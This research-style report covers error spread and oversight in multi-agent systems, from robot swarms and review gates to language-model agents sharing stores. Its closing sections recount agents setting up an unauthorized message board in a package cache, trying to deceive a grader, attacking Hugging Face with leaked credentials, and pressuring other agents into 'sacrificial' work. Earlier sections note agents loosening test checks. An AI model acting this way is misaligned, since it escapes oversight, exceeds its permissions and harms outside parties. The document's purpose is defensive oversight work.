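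These figures are extrapolations from trials with ten robots, and the 10 percent limit may be wrong for larger swarms. The argument also applies only to what Bjerknes and Winfield call team work, in which the result depends on interaction among the members, and not to parallel work, in which each robot could finish the job alone. Coding agents that fix unrelated bugs are doing parallel work, so a stuck agent delays little besides its own task. Agents changing interdependent modules are doing something closer to team work, like the robots at the beacon.

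Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need more reliable robots, an active way of dealing with faulty ones, or both. They compare the active approach to an immune response. Millard likewise says in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (2016) that adding robots cannot solve the problems that partly failed ones cause.

### Errors that members share

The independence assumption matters just as much when agents check one another's work. Suppose three reviewers each misjudge 10 percent of proposed changes, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability $3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 = 0.027$ and all three with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$, so the majority errs 2.8 percent of the time. If the reviewers always make the same errors, the majority errs 10 percent of the time, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. Copies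 of one language model with the same instructions may be close to this case because they have the same training.

Real groups probably fall in between. The reviewers in the middle column below act as a single reviewer on half the changes and independently on the rest.

| Reviewers | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |
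| 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |

The middle column never falls below 5 percent, however many reviewers the overseer adds. When reviewers are wrong together, they agree, so an overseer who watches for disagreement will get no warning.

An overseer can estimate the overlap by giving two reviewers 1,000 changes whose correct verdicts are already known. If each reviewer errs on 10 percent and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about ten changes. If both are wrong on 55, their errors overlap about as much as in the middle column. In that case, a different model or a test that does not rely on a model's judgment might be more useful than another copy of the same model.

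### Detecting faulty neighbors

A robot swarm has no central monitor, so the robots have to notice when one of them fails. Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009), in *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, borrowed a method from fireflies that flash in unison. Each robot flashes its lights at regular intervals and adjusts its timing to its neighbors' until they flash together. If a robot breaks down completely, it stops flashing, and its neighbors can tell that it has failed. In tests with real and simulated robots, the method detected failures correctly and promptly. Simulated swarms whose robots could repair one another survived fairly high failure rates.

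A robot that stops flashing has probably failed completely, which Winfield and Nembrini found to be the least harmful kind of failure. But a robot with broken motors can keep flashing in time with the others. Similarly, a program that regularly reports that it is running may still be producing wrong results.

Danesh Tarapore, Jon Timmis and Anders Christensen developed a method that looks for unusual behavior instead. Each robot observes simple features of how its neighbors move and respond to others. An algorithm modeled on the immune system learns during the task which combinations of features are common, and treats rare ones as possible faults. In a 2019 study, seven physical robots performed three standard swarm tasks while the experimenters introduced faults in sensors and motors. The robots reliably detected faults in one another, even when the swarm changed its behavior during a run.

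Learning during the task makes such changes manageable. If nine robots are moving and one is standing still, the still one is suspicious, but if the whole swarm stops to gather, standing still becomes normal. However, the method tests whether behavior is common rather than correct, so a healthy robot would look abnormal if most of the others had the same fault. A legitimate specialist could also look abnormal, such as the only coding agent in a group that reads many files and changes few because it reviews the others' work for security problems. An overseer should therefore investigate outliers rather than remove them automatically.

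In Millard's method, each robot simulates its neighbors and treats a large difference between their simulated and actual behavior as a fault. Because the method doesn't compare robots with the majority, it could expose a fault that most of the swarm shares. But it requires an accurate model of a healthy robot, just as Hudlická and Lesser's diagnosis required a model of a healthy vehicle tracker.

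### Ledgers that limit dishonest robots

Researchers call a robot Byzantine if it sends false information, whether because it is broken or because someone has tampered with it. Volker Strobel, Eduardo Castelló Ferrer and Marco Dorigo tested a defense against such robots in 2018, using simulated robots that had to decide which of two colors covered more of the floor. The robots recorded their votes on a blockchain, a ledger that every member can copy and that no single member can rewrite. A program on the ledger combined the votes and excluded robots whose records were inconsistent. When some robots were Byzantine, this worked clearly better than an existing method of making collective decisions without a ledger.

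In 2023 Strobel, Dorigo and Alexandre Pacheco reported a version in which robots needed tokens to influence the group. The program on the ledger gave each robot tokens based on how useful its contributions were, so Byzantine robots soon ran out. The method neutralized their influence in experiments with up to 24 physical robots that measured a feature of their surroundings together. The researchers also studied it in simulations with more than 100 robots.

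In a simplified example, five robots start with 10 tokens each and pay 2 tokens to submit each estimate. Four estimate that about 40 percent of the floor is white, and the fifth estimates 90 percent. The program divides the 10 tokens collected among the four whose estimates agree, giving each 2.5. If this pattern continues, the fifth robot has no tokens left after five rounds and can no longer submit estimates.

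The program in this example rewards agreement without access to the true color of the floor, so if four robots had the same faulty sensor, the only accurate robot would lose its tokens. The method is therefore safest when most members are honest and their errors are independent. It also needs reliable identities, because a member that could register repeatedly would receive new tokens each time.

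For coding agents, the equivalent of a token could be the right to post findings to a common board without review. If this right depended on results confirmed by tests, rather than on agreement with other agents, a correct minority would not be punished. The overseer could keep the record in an ordinary database. A blockchain is useful mainly when no member or operator can be trusted to keep the record.

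### Error spread in language-model groups

Research on language-model groups has so far listed failures more often than it has measured how they spread. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven systems on more than 200 tasks, using six expert annotators. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes the resulting collection as 1,642 records of runs and connects the three categories to places where a person or program could check the work: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for declaring the task finished. The categories help an overseer decide where to look, but a count of failures does not show how far any one error spread.

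Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports experiments that measured error amplification, which is how much an individual agent's mistakes carry through to the final result. Groups of agents that worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, while groups with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. These factors show that working separately is a poor protection against errors if nobody checks the results before combining them. They are not failure rates, so an overseer cannot use them to work out how often a group will fail.

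An invented example shows how large factors can arise. Ten agents each write one part of a program, each part independently has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious error, and the program fails if any part contains one. This is a 10-out-of-10 system, which fails with probability $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40 percent, eight times the rate for a single part. A coordinator that catches three quarters of the errors cuts the rate for each part to 1.25 percent and the program's probability of failure to 12 percent. If the ten agents instead all solved the same problem and voted, they would do much better than any one of them, again assuming independent errors. The effect of adding agents therefore depends on how the group combines their work.

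Corkill and Lesser avoided a central coordinator because its errors can reach every agent and its failure can stop the whole group. Coordination did not always help in the Google experiments. Groups with a central coordinator performed 80.9 percent better than a single agent on financial reasoning, which divides easily into separate parts. But on tasks that required a long sequence of dependent steps, every kind of group did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. The researchers blame the effort of communicating, which broke up the reasoning. This means a group can do badly even if none of its members is faulty.

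Some newer case studies closely resemble distraction. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines groups of agents that estimated probabilities. In one case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, the agents criticized one another's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. This is a warning about peer review, because the criticism was meant to remove errors. In a third, the agents settled near the midpoint of their estimates. These are single cases chosen to illustrate ways of failing, so they don't show how common each failure is.

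*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes more broadly between an agent's existing faults, which interaction can make more or less common, and new failures that no agent has alone. Testing each agent separately would miss the new failures and give a misleading estimate of how often the existing faults occur.

The kinds of failure also depend on what the agents share. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares Cemri and colleagues' list, which came from systems with a common coordinator and workspace, with failures in teams whose agents serve different people and keep private information. Some failures on the list, such as losing or resetting a shared conversation, did not arise in these teams because each agent had its own context. Other failures arose only because the agents had separate owners or private information. Dividing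 a group therefore changes which failures an overseer should look for.

A more direct way to study how errors spread is to introduce faults deliberately and track their effects. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, describes MAS-FIRE, a test that does this with 15 types of fault. Some occur within an agent, such as memory loss or choosing the wrong tool, and others occur between agents, such as ambiguous roles, endless message loops, and blind trust in what another agent says. Groups with a shared pool of messages had a 25 percent advantage in handling memory faults, presumably because an agent that lost information could read it again. Overlapping data in the Hearsay-II network had a similar benefit. But a shared pool can also deliver one agent's false statement to all the others, so an overseer can't assume that a group that handles lost information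 well will handle false information equally well.

An overseer could run both tests on a copy of the workspace. The first would delete a useful note and measure how much extra work the agents need to replace it. The second would add a harmless false figure and use the log to trace which agents read it, which repeated it, and whether any checked it before it reached the final result. The number of steps before someone corrects the figure is particularly useful, since the agents may build more work on it at every step. If the false figure often reaches the final result, the overseer can add checks at the handoffs where agents repeated it, or a merge gate that blocks unsupported claims.

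## Building rules into the shared workspace

A merge gate controls which of the agents' changes enter the common code, without altering the agents themselves. Researchers on multi-agent systems developed this approach of putting rules into the shared medium well before language-model agents existed. It is useful when different people have built the agents and the overseer cannot inspect or alter them. But a rule in the medium applies only to actions that pass through it, so its value depends on what other channels the agents can use.

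### The environment as a designed component

In *Environment as a first class abstraction in multiagent systems*, Weyns, Omicini and Odell (2006) object that designers often handle an agent system's environment case by case, as a mixture of databases, networks and other resources. They propose designing it as a component with its own responsibilities, including controlling how agents interact and access resources.

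They distinguish three levels of support that an environment can give agents. At the first, agents use resources directly, such as by writing to a database or opening a network connection to another agent. The second only makes this more convenient, by offering operations such as "add an appointment" in place of database commands. At the third, the environment enforces laws on what agents can perceive, what their actions do and which messages they can exchange. An agent's action is then only an attempt, so if two agents try to change the same record, a law can let one change through and refuse the other.

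Weyns and colleagues describe a warehouse where automatic vehicles coordinate through a virtual map. Before a vehicle moves, its software agent marks the area the vehicle will occupy along its path. If no other mark overlaps, the vehicle drives on. Otherwise, the priorities of the loads and vehicles determine which goes first. Agents also mark congested routes. These marks fade with time, but path reservations stay until the agent removes them. A reservation that faded while the vehicle was still there could cause a collision.

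The vehicles had few ways to bypass the map. They could change their physical surroundings only by picking up and dropping loads, and they could communicate only over a wireless network. A coding agent with a command line has many more ways to bypass a shared workspace. If it can open its own network connection, it is back at the basic level, where none of the laws apply.

### Coordination artifacts and programmable tuple spaces

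*Coordination Artifacts* (Omicini, Ricci and colleagues, 2004) proposed building such rules into separate, reusable objects. A later paper with the same title (Ricci and Viroli, 2005) gave each object three parts: operations that agents can call, instructions for using them, and rules that determine how the object responds. In one example, an agent that wants to start a task calls the operation "taskStart". The call completes only when it is the agent's turn, and the agent receives a token to return when it finishes. Unlike a blackboard scheduler, this object does not need to estimate the value of each contribution.

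Engineers should be able to inspect a coordination artifact, log its activity, freeze it, run it step by step and change its rules while the agents are working. An overseer could then correct a faulty rule in one place without rewriting every agent's instructions.

The main working example is the tuple center, which *From Tuple Spaces to Tuple Centres* (2001) defines as a tuple space with programmable reactions to what agents read and write. Suppose task C needs the results of tasks A and B. Ricci and Viroli program the tuple center with two reactions, one for each result, so that no agent needs to know the overall plan. When A's result arrives, the first reaction checks for B's and does nothing if it is missing. When B's result arrives, the second reaction finds both, removes them and posts a record that task C is ready, with the two results attached. The agent responsible for C has been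 waiting for this record and can now begin.

These reactions enforce the order of work inside the tuple center, but they don't check who posted a result. A faulty agent could make C's agent start too early by posting a false result for A or by posting the record for C. C's agent could also start early if it got the results elsewhere, such as from a shared folder. Paredes García notes that smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, are present-day coordination artifacts.

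### Law-governed interaction

Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction*, consider software agents written by different organizations that have little reason to trust one another. Their method places a trusted program, called a controller, between each agent and the network. All the controllers in a group apply the same explicit rules, called the law, to every message their agents send or receive under it. Each controller also keeps a record of its agent's role, privileges or budget, which the agent cannot change directly.

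The main example is a law that limits the load on a database. An agent can send a query only if its budget is above zero, and each query uses one unit. If an agent with two units sends three queries, its controller forwards the first two and ignores the third. If the agent gives both units to another agent, the controller deducts them before it forwards the transfer, so the agent cannot spend them twice. In a later version of the law, if an agent sends no query for 10 seconds, its controller returns the agent's budget to the regulator that hands out budgets. The controller does this by itself, so the law works even if the agent has stopped responding.

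Like Corkill and Lesser, Minsky and Ungureanu wanted to avoid a central coordinator, partly because it could become a bottleneck. They calculated that a controller on each agent's own machine would add about 2 percent to the time a message takes to cross a wide-area network, compared with about 100 percent for a central coordinator. The calculation assumed controllers more than three times as fast as their prototype. If agents might tamper with a controller on their own machine, it has to run elsewhere, and the added time rises to about 200 percent. This is still acceptable for language-model agents, because a message that took 0.1 seconds would take 0.3 seconds, while one step of an agent's work may take minutes.

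Agents join voluntarily, and the law covers only the messages they send under it. A service can make joining practically compulsory by refusing all other messages, but two agents with a separate connection can still exchange messages outside the law. The controllers also have no access to what happens inside an agent. *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks* (Minsky, 2014) extends the idea to a framework that controls messages among a system's components and between them and the outside world, whatever code they run. An overseer who wants this protection has to find every route between the agents. This includes stores that seem to have nothing to do with communication, such as the one in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, which the agents' instructions presented only as a way to avoid repeating intermediate work.

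A controller can enforce only rules that a program can check. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the formal rules of older agent systems with the natural-language principles that guide language-model agents. A designer could prove that agents obeying the formal rules would never cause gridlock, for example. With language-model agents, a controller can still check that a message comes from the right agent and names a real task, but it is much harder to check that the text is accurate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the meaning of such messages can drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step.

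### A task board with three rules

Suppose 20 coding agents share a task board, and the overseer adds three rules. The board labels every entry with its author's identity, using the agent's login rather than what the agent writes. A claim on a task expires after an hour. No code or finding takes effect until someone other than its author approves it.

Agent 7 claims the task of correcting a date calculation and then crashes. After an hour the board reopens the task, and agent 12 claims it. *Axiomatic shared-medium coordination for stigmergic systems* states that on a board like this, no more than one agent should hold the claim on a task at any time.

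If agent 7 was only slow, it may submit its work after its claim has expired and agent 12 has started. The board can reject the late work by numbering each claim and accepting work only under the current number. The time limit also has to balance interrupting slow agents against waiting for crashed ones. If 14 tasks in 100 take more than an hour and two take more than two hours, a one-hour limit interrupts 14 working agents. A two-hour limit interrupts only two, but a crash then blocks a task for twice as long. If agents can renew their claims, the board should require evidence of progress, such as a newly passing test.

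Agent 12 submits a correct fix with a note that wrongly says every date in the program is in Greenwich time. The reviewer runs the tests, which pass, and approves both. Other agents then rely on the note. When someone discovers the mistake, the overseer can use the author's identity to find agent 12's other entries, which may contain the same error. The overseer also needs a log of reads to find the agents that used the note, but none of the three rules provides one.

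| Failure | What the rules do | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| An agent crashes while holding a task | Expiry reopens the task | Half-finished files |
| An agent posts under another's name | The board records the real login | Nothing prevents it if agents share a login |
| An agent posts a false finding | Review may stop it, and authorship helps with the cleanup | Errors that author and reviewer share |
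| Two changes work alone but not together | Nothing, if the reviewer checks each separately | A test of the combined program has to catch it |
| An agent reads a secret | Nothing, because all three rules concern writing | The board needs limits on reading |
| Two agents communicate through a package cache | Nothing | The overseer has to close or monitor the cache |

The overseer also has to decide who can read entries that are waiting for review. If other agents can read them, they may act on an entry before anyone approves it, but hiding the entries deprives them of early progress notes like those that helped the agents in Barcelona. A reasonable compromise is to publish simple status marks immediately and hold code and free text for review. Status marks can still carry a hidden message, but a much shorter one than a paragraph of text can. For example, an agent can signal four bits by choosing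 which of 16 open tasks to claim.

### Merging edits automatically

A board can also enforce a rule that simultaneous edits never block each other. Pugachev (2025) tested this in *CodeCRDT* with up to five agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model now well behind the best. The agents edited a document whose copies merge changes automatically and always end up identical. One agent wrote an outline with placeholders, which other agents claimed and replaced with code.

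To claim a placeholder, an agent writes its name in the document, waits 50 milliseconds and checks whether its name is still there. If two agents write at almost the same moment, the merging rule chooses one winner. Abandoned claims expire after 120 seconds. Pugachev proves that no two agents can win the same placeholder, but the proof assumes that all copies of the document match before the agents check. Half of the updates took longer than 50 milliseconds to arrive and 5 percent took longer than 200, so two agents could sometimes both conclude that they had won. A board that decides each claim in one place avoids this problem.

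Pugachev compared parallel agents with agents working one after another on six small web applications, with 50 runs of each kind.

| Application | One after another | In parallel | Change in time | Change in amount of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45 s | 36 s | −21% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69 s | 64 s | −7% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56 s | 52 s | −7% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64 s | 83 s | +29% | +98% |
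| Pomodoro timer | 56 s | 76 s | +36% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualizer | 66 s | 93 s | +39% | +189% |

Parallel work was faster for the three applications whose parts were fairly independent and slower for the three whose parts shared a lot of data. But Pugachev judged how interdependent the parts were only after seeing the finished code. Pugachev blames the slowdowns on the extra code the parallel agents wrote rather than on coordination, because they took less time per character on five of the six applications. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the extra code may itself result from working separately, if each agent added its own optimizations and safety checks without seeing the whole program. Someone waiting for the application also cares about the total time.

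Automatic merging worked as intended, and nobody had to merge text by hand in any run. But text that merges cleanly can still contain two declarations of the same variable or parts that expect different types of data. Pugachev inspected 60 of the 600 runs and estimates that 5 to 10 percent had such conflicts, but also gives rates of 20 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones. These figures can't all be right, because any average of 20 and 80 percent is at least 20 percent. The true frequency is uncertain, but overseers should still test the merged program.

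### Stores with access limits and histories

Agents often share notes as well as code. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes MemClaw, a memory store that divides entries into areas with different readers. It records where each entry came from and which version is current, and controls how entries pass between groups of agents. *Terrarium*'s boards also keep a full history, but MemClaw adds rules about who can see it.

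In tests of MemClaw, researchers reconstructed the complete origin of the entries, and entries spread correctly wherever they measured this. The tests also found two faults in how the store applied its rules. One let an agent get around the limits on readers by requesting an entry directly by its identifier, which the developers have since fixed. Access rules therefore have to cover every way of reading the store.

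The other fault came from the order of two checks. The store removes duplicates as soon as an entry arrives but looks for contradictions later. For example, a new note might correct a service's port from 8080 to 8081. The store can mistake it for a duplicate of the old note because the wording is so similar, and discard it before the contradiction check runs. Each check may work properly on its own, so testers need to try them together.

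### Review load and merged defects

Review rules invite the objection that they either hold up the work or become rubber stamps. *Instant Software Factories* has the most direct evidence, from two groups of coding agents at one organization. The larger group had about 30 scheduled agents that coordinated only through GitHub. They maintained a tool that applies security patches, and the researchers observed them for 15 days. (The stop switch that agents check before every write belongs to a newer design, which the researchers have not yet evaluated.)

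Daily merges rose from 2.2 to about 35 after the agents started. On day 7 the team added a merge queue, which automatically rejected 29 changes that failed checks and delayed the others by a median of 26 minutes. The queue was not a serious bottleneck, since the median issue took 46 hours to fix and daily merges doubled over the same period. However, the 26 minutes exclude time spent waiting for a person, and the researchers say that review and the capacity to run tests did limit the pace.

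The evidence for rubber-stamping is stronger. A second person approved 534 of the 541 merged changes, and one reviewer approved 502 without requesting a correction. That is 33 approvals a day over 15 days, which would have taken five and a half hours a day at ten minutes each. At least 25 of the 450 fixed issues, or 5.6 percent, later proved to have been fixed incorrectly. Of these fixes, 17 broke another case of the same problem and eight left part of it unsolved. Since only seven changes lacked a second person's approval, most of the bad fixes had almost certainly passed human review. The reviewer may have read every change carefully and still missed subtle faults, but the approvals added little protection either way.

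The smaller group repaired a system for validating security patches. It merged only 21 fixes in 17 days, after another agent screened them, and people amended seven of them. This suggests that people intervene more when they have fewer changes to consider, though the two groups also differed in their code, their checks and the consequences of a mistake. Despite this review, three of 14 problems came back when the researchers reran the fixed cases.

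In the larger group, checking fixes after the merge worked better than requiring approval before it. Reports, mostly from agents that looked for bugs, identified 22 of the 25 bad fixes within a day. The median fix waited 3.9 days for a release, which gave developers time to correct 14 of the 25 before users received them. Seven reached users uncorrected. The wait before release therefore provided some of the protection that the reviewer had not, but it also delayed good fixes.

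The agents also wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the automatic testing process, and seven of these loosened a check. People reviewed these changes, but review is weak protection if the reviewer approves nearly everything. The researchers found no sign that the agents were deliberately gaming the tests. They plan to try hidden tests that run before merging and that the agents cannot edit. They need more than 800 fixes in each half of the experiment to detect a halving of the error rate.

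An overseer can find out sooner whether a review gate works by adding known faults to a test copy of the queue. If the reviewer approves 18 of 20 faulty changes, the review mostly adds delay. The overseer could then let automatic tests handle low-risk changes and have people review only changes that affect users, permissions or the tests.

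## Language-model agents that found one another through shared storage

Workspace rules do not help when the overseer does not realize that agents share a store. A controlled experiment from 2026, with four agents and some simple arithmetic, isolates what leads language-model agents to use such a store. The OpenAI case from the same year, in which about 1,200 agents organized themselves through a package cache, shows how far such contact can go.

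### Two halves of one calculation

Pekka Abrahamsson and seven colleagues at Tampere University in Finland reported the experiment in November 2026 in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. Each run had four agents, all copies of one model. Two of them needed each other's results, and the other two had problems they could solve alone. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and another had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, but neither had the other's number.

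The instructions described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and ended with "check your workspace again before submitting". An agent had up to 20 steps, and at each one it could list the entry names, read or write an entry, or submit its answer. The entries did not show who had written them.

In this run, all four agents looked at the store and found it empty. Each then saved its own result. The two dependent agents saved theirs under the names C_A and C_B, which appeared in their tasks. When they listed the entries again, each saw the name of the half it lacked, read that entry and submitted the correct answer, 1326. The run took about three minutes.

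The researchers tested nine models, mostly with 50 runs each. They counted a run as cross-agent reading if any agent read an entry last written by another, and as a joint success if both dependent agents submitted the right answer. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol without access to the original system. In the table, a run counts as "half saved" if at least one dependent agent wrote to the store.

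| Model | Half saved | Cross-agent reading | Joint success | Cross-agent reading in the rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 | Too few valid runs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 of 49 | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 | 42 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34 of 49 | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 | 7 of 28 |
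| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 | 4 of 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |

Stronger models were not consistently more likely to coordinate. OpenAI's smallest model read other agents' entries in most runs, and Google's Pro model never did. The models differed mainly in whether their agents saved results at all. Across both versions, a listing showed an agent another agent's entry in 501 runs, and in 493 of those an agent then read an entry that another had written.

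When the researchers put both halves in the store before the start, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in all 50 runs of each version, and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 48 and 50, so the models at the bottom of the table did read the store. A model that never writes to a shared store may still use what others leave there. Its behavior in a group of its own copies is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in a mixed group, though the experiment did not test mixed groups.

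### A private store and a missing sentence

The researchers then made each agent's store really private, without changing the instructions. GPT-6 Astra's joint successes fell from 49 of 50 runs to 0 in the original version and from 47 of 50 to 0 in the rebuilt one. Its agents still saved their halves in every run. They also used the store more often, listing and reading it again although the missing value never arrived. Since only the sharing had changed, this is strong evidence that the shared store made the successes possible.

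Another test kept the store shared but removed the instruction to check the workspace again. Cross-agent reading by GPT-6 Astra fell from 50 of 50 runs to 1 of 50 in both versions. Every dependent agent looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and its partner's first entry typically appeared one step later. With the instruction, 99 of 100 agents in the original version and 97 of 100 in the rebuilt one looked again after the partner had written, but none did without it. Agents without the instruction were also less likely to save anything. A dependent agent wrote to the store in only 28 of 50 runs in the original version and 23 of 50 in the rebuilt one.

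A developer might add that sentence to make agents more careful. It does not mention other agents, so someone searching the instructions for permission to collaborate would miss it. The effect varied by model. Removing the sentence cut cross-agent reading by GPT-5.4 mini from 33 to 11 of 50 runs in the original version but had no clear effect in the rebuilt one. Claude Sonnet 5 seldom read other agents' entries with or without the sentence.

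Other wording changes may matter too. The second researcher ran a version with newly written instructions that told each agent the other value was not given. In this version, GPT-6 Astra read across agents in 41 of 50 runs but reached joint success in only 13.

### Accidental reads and the question of intent

Some cross-agent reads are accidents. In the run described above, the two agents with independent problems both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", so one agent's 77 replaced the other's 52. The agent that had written 52 then read 77, noted that 77 was wrong and submitted 52. The count of cross-agent reads includes this one, although neither agent needed anything from the other.

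Such collisions can account for most cross-agent reads. With the new instructions, GPT-5 nano read other agents' entries in 17 of 50 runs without listing the store. In 61 of its 76 cross-agent reads, an agent returned to a name it had already used, often "calc" or "temp", and found that another agent had overwritten the value. Only two of the 17 runs included a read of a name the reader had not used before. The researchers suggest that overseers monitor cross-agent reads but exclude those in which an agent returns to its own entry name. The excluded reads still deserve attention, because a less careful agent might have submitted 77.

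The software also distorted the results. GPT-5.4 lost 49 of 50 runs in the rebuilt version because the program rejected replies containing several commands. The same problem affected GPT-5.4 mini. Many of its rejected replies began with a command to write, so its surviving runs probably understate how often it would have left something for others to find.

The experiment does not show that any agent wrote an entry for another to read. GPT-6 Astra saved its half just as often when the store was private, as one would expect if it were keeping notes for itself. In the original version, 381 dependent agents read another agent's entry. The researchers searched the recorded reasoning of these agents and found that only 21 mentioned another worker, agent or process. None of the 100 running on GPT-6 Astra did. Most of the agents seem only to have looked up a value that their task had named.

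Those names gave the agents a common vocabulary, which made the store easy to use. File paths, package names and task numbers give agents in a real workspace a similar vocabulary. The researchers recommend treating any shared store as a communication channel, by giving each agent its own area unless sharing is intended and by logging who wrote what.

### The first notes in OpenAI's package cache

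In the OpenAI case, agents did write to one another on purpose. The main accounts appeared on August 26, 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the company's longer technical report. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR concentrated on July 7 to 13, so OpenAI is the only source for most earlier and later events.

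The store was Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI ran so that agents in isolated test environments could install software. OpenAI meant most of these agents to work alone, and many weren't allowed to use the internet. But they shared one copy of Artifactory, and at first they also shared a login.

On May 12, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed. According to OpenAI, it left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and write their own. Similar exchanges elsewhere in training often started when an agent saved a note for itself or tested what a system could do. Other agents noticed the note and inferred that they were not alone. The agents in Finland also kept notes that others found, but the agents in training began addressing one another.

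OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes the unofficial messaging resulted from that training. When it reviewed one of the training runs for the model behind the incident, it found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication had stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. OpenAI discovered this trend only after the incident.

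By July 4, agents were using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on July 6, which erased the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests the next day. By July 8, agents had built a new board without the old messages. OpenAI notes that the agents ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed, so the model may have retained the habit.

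The new board consisted of directory names, which agents could create with only the minimal permissions they needed to install packages. Even before anyone posted a message, an agent could detect other agents from their ordinary work, because the cache showed which packages they had fetched. One agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841 after its assigned task, concluded that the task was impossible and created a directory whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

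### From impossible tasks to Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI says its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason longer.

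The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. If they are right, that is at least 269 tasks, so some of the 700 tasks with a correct answer must be broken ones that were solved by a shortcut.

Agents on the board soon found a way to obtain flags without solving their tasks, but they believed a grader would read the record of their work and reject these answers. OpenAI's grader did not check the record, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader. An agent's run normally ended when it submitted an answer, so it could not return to the board to report whether the answer had passed. The false belief therefore went uncorrected, and hundreds of agents based plans on it.

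The agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the grader worked. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. The attack grew quickly the next day. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90 percent soon took part.

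METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13. About 700 agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of them ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. The agents gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and some private data before the company shut them out on July 13.

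### Coordinators, recruits and the rules of the board

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 gave its notes to this successor, which decided that agents were duplicating too much effort and began assigning work. METR estimates that the successor sent about 10 percent of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that could be traced to the successor.

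Nobody at OpenAI had made this agent a coordinator. Its large budget and the notes it inherited probably helped it become one, though it had the same task as its predecessor. The agents below it had roles that another agent had assigned. Someone who read only one of their transcripts might see an agent carrying out an instruction and not realize that it came from a group no one had authorized.

Coordination also moved between agents. Agents called JAN183411 and LILY helped direct the Hugging Face attack, and the successor was not one of its main coordinators. Removing the most active coordinator on July 10 might therefore not have prevented the attack. Similarly, in the threshold model, other workers take over a task when its specialist leaves. Early on July 12, many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment for reasons METR could not determine, and activity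 then fell. Because so many ordinary members also stopped, the drop does not show how much the group depended on its coordinators.

Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the other agents information. One recruit wrote in its reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

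The board had no control component, so the agents developed their own rules for shared resources. They used HOLD to tell others to wait or leave something alone, STOP to tell them to halt, VETO to reject a proposed action and GO to give permission to proceed. An agent could also claim ownership of a resource. In one case, a file that a team depended on disappeared, and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to write the file. The teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

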